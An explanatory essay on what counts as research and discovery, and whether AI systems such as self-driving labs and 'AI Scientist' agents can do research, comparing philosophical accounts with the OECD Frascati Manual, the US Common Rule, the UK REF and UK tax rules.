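# Defining Research as the Generation of New Knowledge, and What It Would Take for an AI to Do Research

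## What is being defined, and why does the definition matter for AI?

The usual definition of research is the attempt to generate new knowledge, and most researchers in any field would accept it. But philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, and the definition does not specify who the knowledge must be new to, whether it must matter to anyone, or what kind of entity can do research. Governments have their own official definitions for statistics and funding. Whether a machine can do research used to concern only a few specialists. It became a practical question when software began to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results, and its makers began to call it a scientist.

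The word "attempt" matters because research can fail to produce a discovery. A team that spends five years testing a drug that turns out to be useless has done research, but it has not made the discovery it hoped for. Discovery implies success, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* defines it as "the process or product of successful scientific inquiry". The product can be a thing, an event, a cause, a property or a theory. For chemistry, *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) sorts the products into physical matter, such as a new molecule; processes, such as a route for making it; and models, which range from a curve fitted to data to a law of nature.

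Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of the process of inquiry must succeed before it counts as a discovery. The narrowest definition counts only the flash of insight. William Whewell, writing in 1840, thought discovery had three parts: a "happy thought", the work of binding known facts together under that thought, and the testing of the result. Most later philosophers dropped the testing, and some kept only the happy thought. The choice matters for AI because a language model that produces a promising hypothesis on request meets the narrowest definition, if a program can have insights at all, but has barely started by Whewell's. Coley and colleagues describe a case in between, where a statistical model picks out an untested molecule and predicts that it will bind strongly to a protein. They think it is ambiguous whether this counts as discovering the compound, and they warn that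 even a very accurate model can produce thousands of false positives when it screens a large library.

A discovery must also be correct. *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* (Duerr and Mills, 2023) describes a model that the philosopher Robert Hudson proposed in 2001. In Hudson's model, a discoverer needs a description good enough to identify the object and a material demonstration that something fits the description. The object must be new to a particular community, and it must in fact be what the discoverer takes it to be. A finding that is later corrected may therefore no longer count as a discovery, though the work behind it still counts as research. It is also not always clear when a discovery happened. Several astronomers saw Uranus before Anders Lexell classed it as a planet, and the historian Thomas Kuhn concluded from cases like this that it is arbitrary to assign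 an exact date or a single discoverer to a new sort of phenomenon.

### Five definitions side by side

Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, asks what it would mean to build an artificial researcher and adopts an explicitly tentative working definition of research. Takagi also quotes a looser definition from a student handbook and a third from *Distributed Science* by Balzan, Campbell and colleagues (2023), which applies a theory of cognition to science as a whole. Two more come from computer scientists of the 1990s who wanted programs to make discoveries. Raúl Valdés-Pérez defined discovery in general, while Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, defined the narrower task of extracting knowledge from large databases.

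| Source | What it defines | Wording | Must the result be new? | Must it have value? | Must people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takagi | Research | "the attempts to produce new knowledge for certain society" | Yes, to a society | No | Not stated |
| Student handbook, quoted in Takagi | Research | "whenever we gather information to answer a question that solves a problem" | No | Yes, it solves a problem | Not stated |
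| Balzan and colleagues | Science | belief updating that serves to "maximize the evidence for a generative model" of the world as people sense and measure it | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Valdés-Pérez, quoted in Coley and colleagues | Discovery | "the generation of novel, interesting, plausible, and intelligible knowledge" | Yes, to whom is not stated | Yes, interest | Yes |
| Fayyad and colleagues | Knowledge discovery in databases | identifying "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data" | Yes, at least to the system | Yes, potential use | Yes, eventually |

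*Distributed Science* describes science as whatever increases the evidence for a generative model. A generative model predicts what the observations should look like. Its evidence, in the statistician's sense, is the probability it assigned to the observations that actually came in, written p(y | m) for data y and model m. Balzan and colleagues meant this as a description of how science works, not as a formal definition, so it would be unfair to fault it for being too broad. Takagi later co-wrote a related paper, *Collective predictive coding as model of science* (Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, 2025), which treats science as Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence, spread across a community without central control.

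In *Discovery Tools For Science Apps*, Valdés-Pérez explains the four conditions by what happens when a program misses them. Scientists will stop using a program if its output is too often familiar, dull, wrong or obscure. A result can meet some of the conditions without meeting them all. For example, the number of blades of grass visible from an office window may well be new, plausible and easy to understand, but it isn't interesting.

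Fayyad and colleagues explain nearly every word of their definition. The process must be non-trivial, meaning it involves some search or inference, so taking the average of a column of numbers does not qualify. A valid pattern holds on new data with some degree of certainty. A useful pattern brings some benefit to the user or the task, such as saving money. The patterns must also be understandable, though perhaps only after someone has cleaned up the output.

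The five definitions share little beyond the idea that someone or something becomes better informed about the world, or at least tries to. Four also require some standard of support, expressed as knowledge, evidence, plausibility or validity. The handbook formula has no such standard, and it would count a traveller's checking a timetable to avoid missing a connection as research.

The definitions differ first on whether research has to succeed. Takagi defines it as an attempt, while Valdés-Pérez and Fayyad's group define a result that meets a standard. A system could therefore do research in Takagi's sense for years without ever meeting the other two definitions. Only the two definitions from computer science require that people understand the result, which makes sense because both were written with someone in mind who had to use the output.

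The sharpest disagreement is over novelty. BACON, an early discovery program from Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others, recovered the forms of well-known scientific laws by searching numerical data for constant ratios, products and differences. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, values it because it showed that a machine could carry out part of the reasoning behind such laws. The laws were new to the program, which meets Fayyad and colleagues' minimum requirement for novelty, but scientists already knew them, so BACON fails Takagi's test. Coley and colleagues also take the stricter view that if people artificially hide what they know and a system then arrives at it, it is reasonable to say that no discovery took place.

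Vague criteria make all this worse. Coley and colleagues call the usual criteria inherently subjective, and Fayyad and colleagues agree about novelty and understandability, though they think certainty and usefulness can often be measured. A RAND commentary, *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), predicted long disputes over AI discovery because "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy in practice. That seems right about borderline results, but it does not explain the disagreement over BACON. Everyone there accepts the same facts about who knew what, but the definitions conflict, so more careful measurement would not help.

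### What people use a definition for

One use of a definition is to sort activities. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI agents, separates discovery workflows, which change the body of evidence, from research communication, which reorganises existing evidence. The distinction is sensible, but many products are hard to classify by it. For example, in February 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature called "deep research". According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the user gives it a prompt and it will "find, analyze, and synthesize hundreds of online sources" and write a report.

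Suppose someone asks the system what doctors know about the causes of migraine. The system has done research by the handbook's definition, since it gathered information to answer a question that somebody needed answered, but not by Takagi's, because neurologists already knew everything in the report and the user asked only for existing knowledge. OpenAI calls the ability to synthesise knowledge "a prerequisite for creating new knowledge", which places the product short of research in the strict sense.

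A system that only reads may still be able to do research, strictly defined. The Arrowsmith program, developed at the University of Chicago, used only the titles and abstracts in Medline, a database of medical papers. Given a disease C, it looked for papers linking C to some intermediate condition B, and for other papers linking B to a possible treatment A. It looked for cases where few or no articles cited both groups of papers. For migraine, it identified magnesium. Some papers reported that magnesium can inhibit "spreading depression", a wave of suppressed activity in the cortex, and others implicated spreading depression in migraine attacks. People then read the papers and judged the link plausible. According to *Discovery Tools For Science Apps*, more than 12 laboratories later reported supporting evidence from clinical or laboratory tests.

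Arrowsmith and the migraine report draw on the same kind of material, but Arrowsmith was used to look for a connection that the medical community did not know about. Under a strict definition, then, whether an AI does research depends on the task, so the same product can do research for one user and not for another.

A definition of discovery also helps settle who deserves credit. In 2018 the International Astronomical Union voted to rename the Hubble Law, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, as the Hubble–Lemaître Law. Duerr and Mills object that the union relied on an account of discovery without stating it. On their own account, discoveries are problems, or solutions to problems, that have advanced scientific knowledge. By that standard, the observed relation between a galaxy's distance and its redshift (the stretching of its light) should carry the names of Slipher, Hubble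 and Humason, and Lemaître should get credit for interpreting it as expansion. Duerr and Mills remark in a footnote that AI raises a similar problem, since an AI system might be a tool, and if so someone's, or a discoverer in its own right. They don't say which it is, but they hold that nobody can answer well without first saying what a discovery is.

Definitions also give builders something to aim at, and here the small print turns into engineering. Graffiti, a University of Houston program that makes mathematical conjectures, shows how Valdés-Pérez's four conditions can become parts of a machine:

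- For novelty, the program keeps a database of its earlier conjectures and does not repeat them.
- For interest, it postpones any conjecture that seems to follow from a more general one still standing.
- For plausibility, it tests each conjecture against a stored file of varied graphs (networks of points and lines) and looks for a counterexample.
- For intelligibility, it keeps to short inequalities of a conventional form.

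Mathematicians have proved many of Graffiti's conjectures and published the results. But the database ensures only that a conjecture is new to Graffiti, so mathematicians have to find out whether it is new to mathematics. A builder who wants the program to determine this has to specify that requirement.

Recent targets are much more ambitious. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) want models that go beyond set tasks to "creating and validating new knowledge", which includes finding the unknowns worth pursuing. The goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge, as King describes it, is to build AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King judges that progress is ahead of schedule. These goals differ because a system could create and validate new knowledge for years without making a Nobel-quality discovery.

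### The kinds of system in question

King separates four classes of system that people tend to confuse. An AI scientific assistant helps with one or more activities, such as literature search, coding or drafting, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step computational work and may go from an idea to a finished report, but it need not interact with the physical world. A self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have set. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for a system that integrates the whole research cycle. Such a system draws on scientific knowledge, forms hypotheses, designs and runs physical or computational experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses, with a stated degree of autonomy.

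Two robots from King's research programme show how the last two classes differ. Adam studied yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously in this way. Eve screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery and used each round of results to decide what to test next. Both ran in a closed loop, but Adam's was mainly for finding out which explanation was true, while Eve's was mainly for searching a large space of chemicals efficiently. King traces AI Scientists to Adam and self-driving laboratories to Eve.

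King is also definite about what does not qualify. Producing valuable predictions does not make a model an AI Scientist, nor does writing a research paper. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts protein structures, and its database covers more than 200 million of them, but people normally set a predictive model's problem, choose its training data and decide what counts as success. An automated laboratory is self-driving only when the system itself selects the experiments and interprets them in a feedback loop.

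Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, classifies systems differently, by the role they play in scientific practice: specialised AI, assistants, agents, and hybrid systems that join computation to laboratory robots. Jedlička has no top class for AI scientists and treats "AI scientist" as a common label for agents. *Quo Vadis?* lists ChatGPT's deep research as an assistant but notes that it already does some of what agents do. King, too, says that the four classes overlap.

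The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024, is a clear example of this problem. It generates ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, drafts a paper and puts the paper through simulated peer review. King discusses it under agentic systems despite its name. Two surveys from 2026 grade its autonomy on scales from L0 to L4, and they disagree because their criteria differ, not because either has its facts wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates it L4, the top level, which on that scale means that a system's results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates it L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", because its scale also takes into account who has the authority to validate the outcome, and people still do.

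*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) tries to limit claims about The AI Scientist to what the evidence supports. It replaces "The AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery" with the more modest claim that the system "automates substantial portions of machine-learning research artifact generation" and can write papers of workshop standard under restricted conditions. The correction is fair, but it applies to a claim about discovery. The weaker claim that The AI Scientist does research, in the sense of attempting to produce new knowledge, may well still hold, unless an attempt requires someone who intends to make it.

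## How do governments and universities decide what counts as research?

Statisticians, tax inspectors and university administrators have to decide every year what counts as research, because money and legal duties depend on the answer. Many start from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for measuring research spending and staff published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines research and experimental development, or R&D, as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge". This is close to Takagi's definition, since it depends on the purpose of the work and not on whether it succeeds. It also covers the study of people and their cultures, as well as work that finds new uses for existing knowledge.

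### The Frascati Manual

Most OECD countries began to collect figures on research around 1960, but they measured different things, so the results were hard to compare. In June 1963 national experts met in Frascati, Italy, and accepted a common standard, a manual drafted by the economist Christopher Freeman. According to the OECD, one original aim was to let governments track research resources over time and compare them with those of other countries. A British institute soon applied the draft definitions to five western European countries, the United States and the Soviet Union. It found the available statistics seriously inadequate and called for a stricter separation between research and related scientific work. Much of the manual still deals with how to separate the two.

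The core definition has hardly changed in seven editions, though its coverage has grown. The third edition, which experts adopted in 1974, added the social sciences and humanities. The 2015 edition changed "knowledge of man" in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002) to refer to "humankind", and set out five criteria that the earlier text had contained only implicitly. The OECD had good reasons to leave the rest alone, since a new definition would break the historical series and many countries' laws refer to the existing one, though it wasn't originally meant for that. Since 2008 the international rules for national accounts have also treated R&D spending as investment. Universities rely on the definition too. The University of Oxford's *Frascati definition of research* applies it to statutory returns, such as the university's figures for research income.

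The manual covers three types of activity. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view, while applied research seeks it for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to create or improve products and processes. For example, studying how a class of polymer-forming reactions behaves is basic research, adjusting one of those reactions to produce a polymer with particular mechanical properties is applied research, and scaling the process up beyond the laboratory is experimental development. Because work with no use in view qualifies, the definition does not require a benefit to society, though individual funders may.

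To count as R&D, an activity must in principle meet all five criteria: it must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

To count as novel, work must aim at new findings. The OECD expects universities to pursue entirely new knowledge, but a company's findings need only be new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying, imitation and reverse engineering do not count, however much the copier learns. The OECD accepts that a project to reproduce an existing result can be novel when it finds possible discrepancies. This leaves the status of a successful repetition unclear, which is related to a wider argument about whether replication is research.

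Creative work rests on original ideas that are not obvious, so routine changes to a product do not count as R&D. Ordinary data processing does not count either, but a project to develop a new method of processing data can. The uncertainty criterion concerns what the project will achieve, how long it will take and what it will cost. A prototype built to test a risky technical concept meets this criterion, but a pre-production unit built to obtain a certificate does not.

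Systematic work has a plan, a budget, and records of both the process and the outcome. Finally, other researchers must be able to use or reproduce the results. This excludes knowledge that stays in the researcher's head. Failures can still qualify, since a record that a hypothesis failed is also useful to others. Confidential findings can also qualify, as long as the company records them for its own researchers.

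These last two criteria stem in large part from the needs of record-keeping. The OECD's draft guidance on software, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), describes planning and budgeting as necessary for measurement, because without them nobody can check whether the work was novel, creative or uncertain. An amateur naturalist with no plan or budget might still discover a new species of beetle, but a statistician would have nothing to count.

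The criteria apply to an activity's purpose, not its physical steps, so the same procedure can count as R&D in one case and not in another. The OECD treats a routine autopsy as medical care, but a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment as R&D. It also counts a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug, but not routine blood tests. The OECD's manual excludes collecting, translating and analysing scientific information as a service, unless the service mainly supports R&D. A report on migraine from ChatGPT's deep research feature would normally fall under that exclusion.

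### Definitions written for other purposes

The Common Rule, the US federal policy that protects people who take part in studies, defines research quite differently, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Generalizable knowledge applies beyond the cases studied, which separates a study of a drug from a doctor's review of how one patient is doing on it. The definition helps determine whether a project needs safeguards such as ethics review and informed consent. Hospitals need to know this before enrolling patients or opening their files, so the definition depends on the work's design, not its result.

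The Common Rule does not require the knowledge to be new. This makes sense because the rule exists to protect participants, and a volunteer in a repeat trial faces much the same risks as one in the original. The rule also deems some activities not to be research, including certain kinds of journalism, biography and public health surveillance. Most people would agree that a biographer does research in the everyday sense, and the exclusion means only that rules designed for experiments on patients fit biography poorly.

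The Research Excellence Framework periodically grades research at British universities and guides the allocation of roughly £2 billion a year in public grants. It defines research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". Assessors need finished work to examine. They also assess the arts, which helps explain why the definition refers to insights rather than knowledge. A performance or a design can qualify if it leads to new insights. The OECD, by contrast, normally excludes artistic performance because it considers performers to be seeking new expression rather than new knowledge.

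Tax authorities have to separate research from ordinary business. British tax reliefs for R&D cost £8.2 billion in 2024–25, according to the *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) from HMRC, the country's tax authority. To qualify, a company's project must seek an advance in a field of science or technology as a whole, not only in the company's own knowledge. It must also try to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty, meaning a question that a competent professional in the field could not readily answer. HMRC expects such a professional to understand the relevant principles, know the current state of the field and have practical experience with a record of success. Doubt about whether customers will buy the product is not enough.

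Research can be hard to separate from ordinary development in a company's accounts. The OECD cites Amazon's 2016 correspondence with the US financial regulator, in which Amazon declined to report R&D separately. It argued that its staff research, design, develop and maintain products at the same time, so any division would be imprecise. A government can require companies to make this division to get tax relief, but it will then depend heavily on the records they choose to keep.

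The definitions also apply at different times. An ethics board decides before the work begins, and a university assessor decides after it has ended. Statisticians usually ask about the past year's spending, and companies claim tax relief for a past accounting period. This timing explains much of the difference in wording, because an ethics board has to judge a plan before anyone knows whether the result will be new, while an assessor can judge what the work produced.

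### One overnight search under four definitions

Suppose a university hospital and a software company set an AI agent to look for unknown effects of common drugs. An epidemiologist plans the project and records its purpose and budget. The agent works through the hospital's patient records overnight and reports that people who took a certain blood-pressure drug had fewer hip fractures. Nobody has reported this link before, and the partners intend to publish it. We can apply each of the four definitions to this project in turn.

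Analyzing the hospital's records is probably R&D under the Frascati Manual, since it resembles the investigation of cancer treatments. The OECD accepts big-data projects only if they meet all five criteria, in particular that someone has identified an original gap in knowledge and committed specific resources to filling it. The partners could count the cost of the analysis but not of keeping the records, because the hospital collected them for patient care.

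One OECD convention makes the case less clear. Phase 4 clinical trials, which continue to test a drug after its approval, count as R&D only if they bring about a further scientific or technological advance. If statisticians applied the same rule to searches of hospital records, this project would count only because it found something. That fits badly with a definition based on the purpose of the work, and with the OECD's acceptance of negative results.

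Under the Common Rule, the search counts as research if the partners designed it to learn about the drug in general, but the same computation on the same records would not count if the hospital only wanted to check its own prescribing. If the search is research, the rule would cover it because it uses living patients' identifiable records, though some studies that reuse existing data are exempt. The British university assessors would accept the work as research once the partners had shared it. To claim tax relief, the company would have to show that a competent professional could not readily have deduced the link.

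Suppose that another group had already published the link. The OECD excludes work that uses available knowledge without trying to expand the state of the art. A team looking for unknown links did try, even though it came second, while a team that reran the published analysis to get the same answer did not. The Common Rule applies either way, as long as the team designed the work to produce general knowledge. University assessors would want to know what the second analysis added. A tax inspector would ask whether the earlier paper was readily available, and a published paper normally is.

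The verdicts change again if the partners never share the result. The OECD still counts the work if someone has recorded the finding so that other researchers, perhaps only the company's own, could use it. A finding that existed only in the agent's working memory and disappeared when the session ended would not count, for the same reason that knowledge kept in a researcher's head does not. British tax relief does not require publication, and it can cover work towards an advance that a rival has already made if the rival has kept the details secret. University assessors could not accept a result that nobody outside the project had received, although they have accepted confidential reports.

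The last variation is the most relevant to AI. Suppose the agent ran a standard statistical test on every possible pairing of a drug with a diagnosis, at a known cost. The team would be certain of getting a complete table but would not know which pairings would stand out. Much of the OECD's explanation of uncertainty concerns time, cost and whether a project can reach its objectives, and this search would not qualify on those grounds. But the OECD also cites uncertainty about "the final results of the study" when it explains why the cancer investigation counts, and the search would meet that standard.

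An Australian tax example supports the more generous reading. As the OECD summarises it, a fictional company trains a model to predict soil moisture and tries different combinations of satellite and weather data. Experts could not have predicted which combination would work, and the company concludes that it can register these trials as core R&D.

Even so, the exhaustive search probably fails the Frascati test, because its creativity is also doubtful. The OECD excludes routine projects in which social scientists apply established methods to a particular problem, and a standard test repeated thousands of times looks similar. But a project can be exhaustive and still qualify. The OECD gives the Human Genome Project, which set out to map all human DNA, as an example of big-data research. That project took 13 years, involved institutions from 18 countries, and was not routine when it began.

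| Case | Frascati Manual | US Common Rule | UK research assessment | UK tax relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New link, planned project, partners will publish | Yes | Yes, if the aim is general knowledge | Yes | Yes, if an expert could not readily deduce the link |
| Another group had already published the link | Yes, if the team was seeking unknown links; no, if it was copying | Yes, if the aim is general knowledge | No, unless the work adds an insight | No, if the earlier result was readily available |
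| The partners never share the result | Yes, if they record it for other researchers | Yes, if the aim is general knowledge | No | Yes, on the same condition as the first case |
| Exhaustive search, certain to deliver a full table | Probably not | Yes, if the aim is general knowledge | Yes, if the partners share a new insight | Probably not |

Only the Common Rule gives the same answer in every row, because the patients' interest in their records does not change. For the statisticians and the tax authority, an agent's reliability can count against it, because automated searches will look more like routine processing as they become cheaper and more predictable, even if the links they find are as new and useful as before. The OECD's draft guidance raises a version of this problem for machine learning, noting that increasing automation can make model development routine, which might call into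 question whether such projects should still count as R&D.

### Does the researcher have to be human?

Of the four texts, the Frascati Manual comes closest to requiring a human researcher. Its creativity criterion excludes routine changes, and from this the OECD concludes that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and that every project needs a researcher. This follows only if machines are limited to routine work, which was doubtful even in 2015, because King's robot Adam had already chosen and run its own experiments. The OECD could still keep the rule for a different reason, such as convenience.

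The requirement is also fairly easy to meet. The OECD defines researchers as professionals engaged in "the conception or creation of new knowledge", and every organisation that performs R&D must have at least one. That person may be an outside contractor and need not work on R&D full-time. The epidemiologist who planned the hospital project meets the requirement, even if she took no part in the search. If the agent had also chosen the question, planned the work and written it up with no professional involved, the project would not be R&D under the manual, however important the finding.

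The OECD wants statisticians to classify R&D workers by the tasks they perform, not by job title, qualifications or seniority. A researcher's typical tasks include developing concepts, running analyses, evaluating results and preparing papers. An AI agent might do all of these, but staff statistics count people and their working hours, so the agent can appear only as a cost, either as software or as a service the hospital buys.

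The OECD also recommends excluding from the staff totals anyone who spends less than a tenth of a working year, or about 20 days, on R&D. A hospital whose only researcher spent two weeks a year supervising AI agents could therefore report research spending but no research staff. In its software guidance, the OECD warns of a related risk that spending and personnel figures could move in inconsistent directions as software takes on a larger role.

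None of the other three definitions specifies who must do the research, but the rules around them do mention people. The Common Rule elsewhere refers to an investigator, "whether professional or student", who has duties towards the people studied. The 2021 British research assessment required universities to submit staff with significant responsibility for research. These provisions imply that some person or institution will answer for the work, but they do not show that a person must have had the idea or carried out the analysis.

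British tax relief for research depends on whether a competent human professional could readily have reached the answer. This test would apply even if an AI did all the technical work. It is unclear whether the professional may use an AI agent. If so, a project might stop qualifying once any expert could quickly get the same result with one. If not, companies could claim relief for solving problems that had become easy for everyone in their industry. HMRC described the professional's knowledge and experience in March 2026 but did not address AI use.

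The OECD's draft guidance of February 2025 classifies the work of people who build AI, taking a machine-learning project stage by stage. Preparing data counts as R&D only when it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Designing and training a model is in most cases experimental development at best, even if engineers call it research, and maintenance is presumed not to count. The draft notes that automation is helping to redefine the role of researchers, but it too has no rule for classifying research done by AI.

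The OECD's final version, published as a technical paper under the same title, also focuses on software development. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's web page for the manual listed this guidance and a set of standard questions for business surveys, but nothing specifically on AI. HMRC's discussion of AI at its March 2026 forum covered its own caseworkers' use of Copilot, a trial of a tool that summarises claims, and standards for tax software. HMRC also announced a pilot, planned for May 2026, in which most small and medium-sized companies could ask whether a project meets the definition of R&D before they claim. A company whose AI agents plan and run their own projects could use the pilot to ask whether that work qualifies.

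## What is the knowledge that research produces, and does it need a knower?

The official definitions do not say what knowledge is, and officials rarely need them to. An inspector can check that a project had a plan, a budget and a real uncertainty without any theory of knowledge. Anyone who wants to build an artificial researcher needs a clearer idea of what it should produce. Takagi takes an answer from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and uses it to explain why the working definition speaks of new knowledge "for certain society". The argument has six steps:

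1. Research is the attempt to produce new knowledge.
2. Knowledge is at least justified true belief. To know something, a person must believe it and have good reason to, and it must be true.
3. Producing knowledge therefore means forming a belief about the world and revising it by truth-conducive justification, the kind that tends to lead to the truth.
4. A belief always belongs to a believer.
5. So knowledge always belongs to someone, and something can be unknown only to someone in particular.
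6. In research, that someone is humanity at large, so a fact does not count as unknown just because one person has never heard of it.

The first step only restates the working definition, but the others need checking.

### Is knowledge justified true belief?

Philosophers often trace the analysis in the second step back to Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls the idea that this analysis was long accepted "a convenient fiction" and notes that its twentieth-century critics were the first to state it explicitly. In the most famous criticism, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) describes people who meet all three conditions but still lack knowledge.

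In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket, and it is true only thanks to the coins in his own.

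The case depends on the assumptions that people can have good reasons to believe something false and that those reasons also support whatever they correctly deduce from it. Both assumptions are hard to give up.

Something similar can happen in research. In the hospital example, suppose the epidemiologist sees that patients recorded as taking the blood-pressure drug had fewer hip fractures, and concludes that the drug protects bones. Unknown to her, a clerk had swapped the codes for two drugs, so these patients had taken a different pill. By coincidence, the blood-pressure drug also protects bones. She has done research and her conclusion is true, but she has not discovered what the drug does.

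Takagi's second step is compatible with Gettier's argument, because it says only that knowledge is *at least* justified true belief. Gettier showed that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge, which leaves open whether each of them is necessary. The third step is harder to defend, because the epidemiologist revised her belief by a method that usually leads to the truth and still did not gain knowledge. Good evidence can also lead a careful team to a false conclusion. Revising beliefs well is therefore a fair description of what researchers try to do, but it does not guarantee that they produce knowledge. This is a minor problem for a definition of research as an attempt, but it would be a serious one for a definition of discovery.

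### A belief revision with numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, makes the third step more precise by treating a belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the hospital has corrected its drug codes and the epidemiologist starts again. Before she looks at the records, she gives the hypothesis that the drug protects bones a probability of 0.2. If the hypothesis is true, the records have a 0.9 chance of showing fewer fractures among patients who took the drug. If it is false, the chance is still 0.3, perhaps because doctors tend to give the drug to healthier people. The records do show fewer fractures.

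This result could have arisen in two ways. The drug might protect bones and the records show it, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18. Or the drug might do nothing for bones and the records wrongly show that it protects them, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24. The total is 0.42, and the hypothesis is true in 0.18 of that, so her confidence should rise from 0.20 to 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43.

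She then gets the same result from a second hospital, with the same error rates. The same calculation raises her confidence from 0.43 to about 0.69. This assumes the two results are independent, meaning that if we knew whether the drug works, learning one result wouldn't change the probability of the other. If doctors at both hospitals give the drug to healthier patients, the same bias could have produced both results, and her confidence should rise by less.

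In the model, as in research, confidence usually grows by degrees, and a negative result is informative too. If the first hospital had shown no difference, her confidence would have fallen from 0.20 to about 0.03. The model also shows why a real test has to carry some risk. Before she opened the records, her expected confidence afterwards, averaged over both possible results, was still exactly 0.20, so nobody can reasonably count on a test to make them more confident.

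But the model doesn't explain where the hypothesis came from. Someone had to think of a link between a blood-pressure drug and bones before anyone could give it a probability, and updating on other hypotheses would not have supplied it. The numbers 0.9 and 0.3 also come from outside the calculation, and much of the scientific work goes into finding them. The model sets no level of confidence at which belief becomes knowledge, and few people would say that an epidemiologist who assigns a probability of 0.69 knows the drug works. It also handles mathematics badly, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, which leaves nothing for a mathematician to learn by proving a theorem.

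### Popper's knowledge without a knower

The philosopher Karl Popper would have accepted that beliefs need believers, but he thought that science was not about beliefs. *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (Popper, 1968) separates physical things and states of mind from "the third world", the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is describing a state of mind, but when an examiner certifies that a thesis is an original contribution to knowledge, the knowledge is a public body of theories and arguments. Most people have something close to this second sense in mind when they define research.

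Popper imagines two disasters. In both, people lose all their machines and tools and everything they had learned about using them. In the first, the libraries survive, and civilisation recovers after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and civilisation does not recover for thousands of years. Immediately after either disaster, nobody knows how to build an engine, so differences in what people believe cannot explain the different outcomes.

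For Popper, a book contains objective knowledge only if somebody could in principle understand it, but nobody needs to have understood it or even written it. He therefore accepts part of the objection that the books matter only because people will read them. He imagines a computer that prints tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries shelve the tables, and nobody ever looks up most of the figures. Popper still counts each figure as objective knowledge, just as a wasps' nest is still a nest after the wasps have left.

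Popper also argues from how scientists behave. They often propose theories without claiming to know or even believe that they are true, and they choose their next project by guessing which line of work looks promising. Once a theory is in writing, other people can criticize it, and scientists can discard it if it is false, whereas an animal may die from holding a false belief. Popper describes a cycle in which scientists start from a problem, propose a tentative theory, remove its errors through tests and criticism, and end up with new problems that nobody planned.

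Popper's view differs from Takagi's on more than belief. According to *A Pocket Popper* in the London Review of Books, Popper thought that science advances by eliminating false theories, and that trying to justify true ones was a mistake. He would therefore have rejected the hospital calculation as a picture of scientific progress, because it counts each success in favour of the hypothesis.

Popper makes a strong case that knowledge can outlast the people who held it. But his concept of objective knowledge is far too broad to be a standard for success in research, since he says that such knowledge can be false or useless. By that standard, a program that prints a million untested guesses has produced a great deal of knowledge. Popper thought it was of no interest whether he was entitled to call an unread table knowledge. The question matters more to someone judging whether an AI has produced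 knowledge, who would have to look at Popper's cycle of criticism to tell a good theory from a pile of guesses.

### Bird's social knower

The philosopher Alexander Bird argues in *Knowing Science* (2022) that science aims at knowledge and that the knower is the scientific community as a whole. His account could fill a gap in Takagi's sixth step, which moves from individual believers to humanity without explaining how a society can know anything.

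According to Jhun's (2025) review of *Knowing Science*, Bird argues against the simplest account of social knowledge, that a society knows whatever its members know. He uses the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd as a group does not know it. Bird also argues that a group can know something that none of its members knows.

Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* discusses the best-known examples, two imaginary scientists. Dr. Q. is a recluse who makes a discovery and dies with the results hidden. Dr. N. publishes in a reputable journal and dies, and everyone forgets the paper. In both cases no living person knows the result. Bird thinks that science knows Dr. N.'s result but not Dr. Q.'s, because other scientists can still find the published paper.

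On this account, a group knows something if it is true, the members who need it can access it, and the group meets three further conditions. The group must produce statements, have some means of making them more likely to be true, such as peer review, and use them in its actions or in further inquiry. Bird's critic Jennifer Lackey summarizes the account this way, and Povich accepts her summary, though Bird does not present the conditions as a complete definition.

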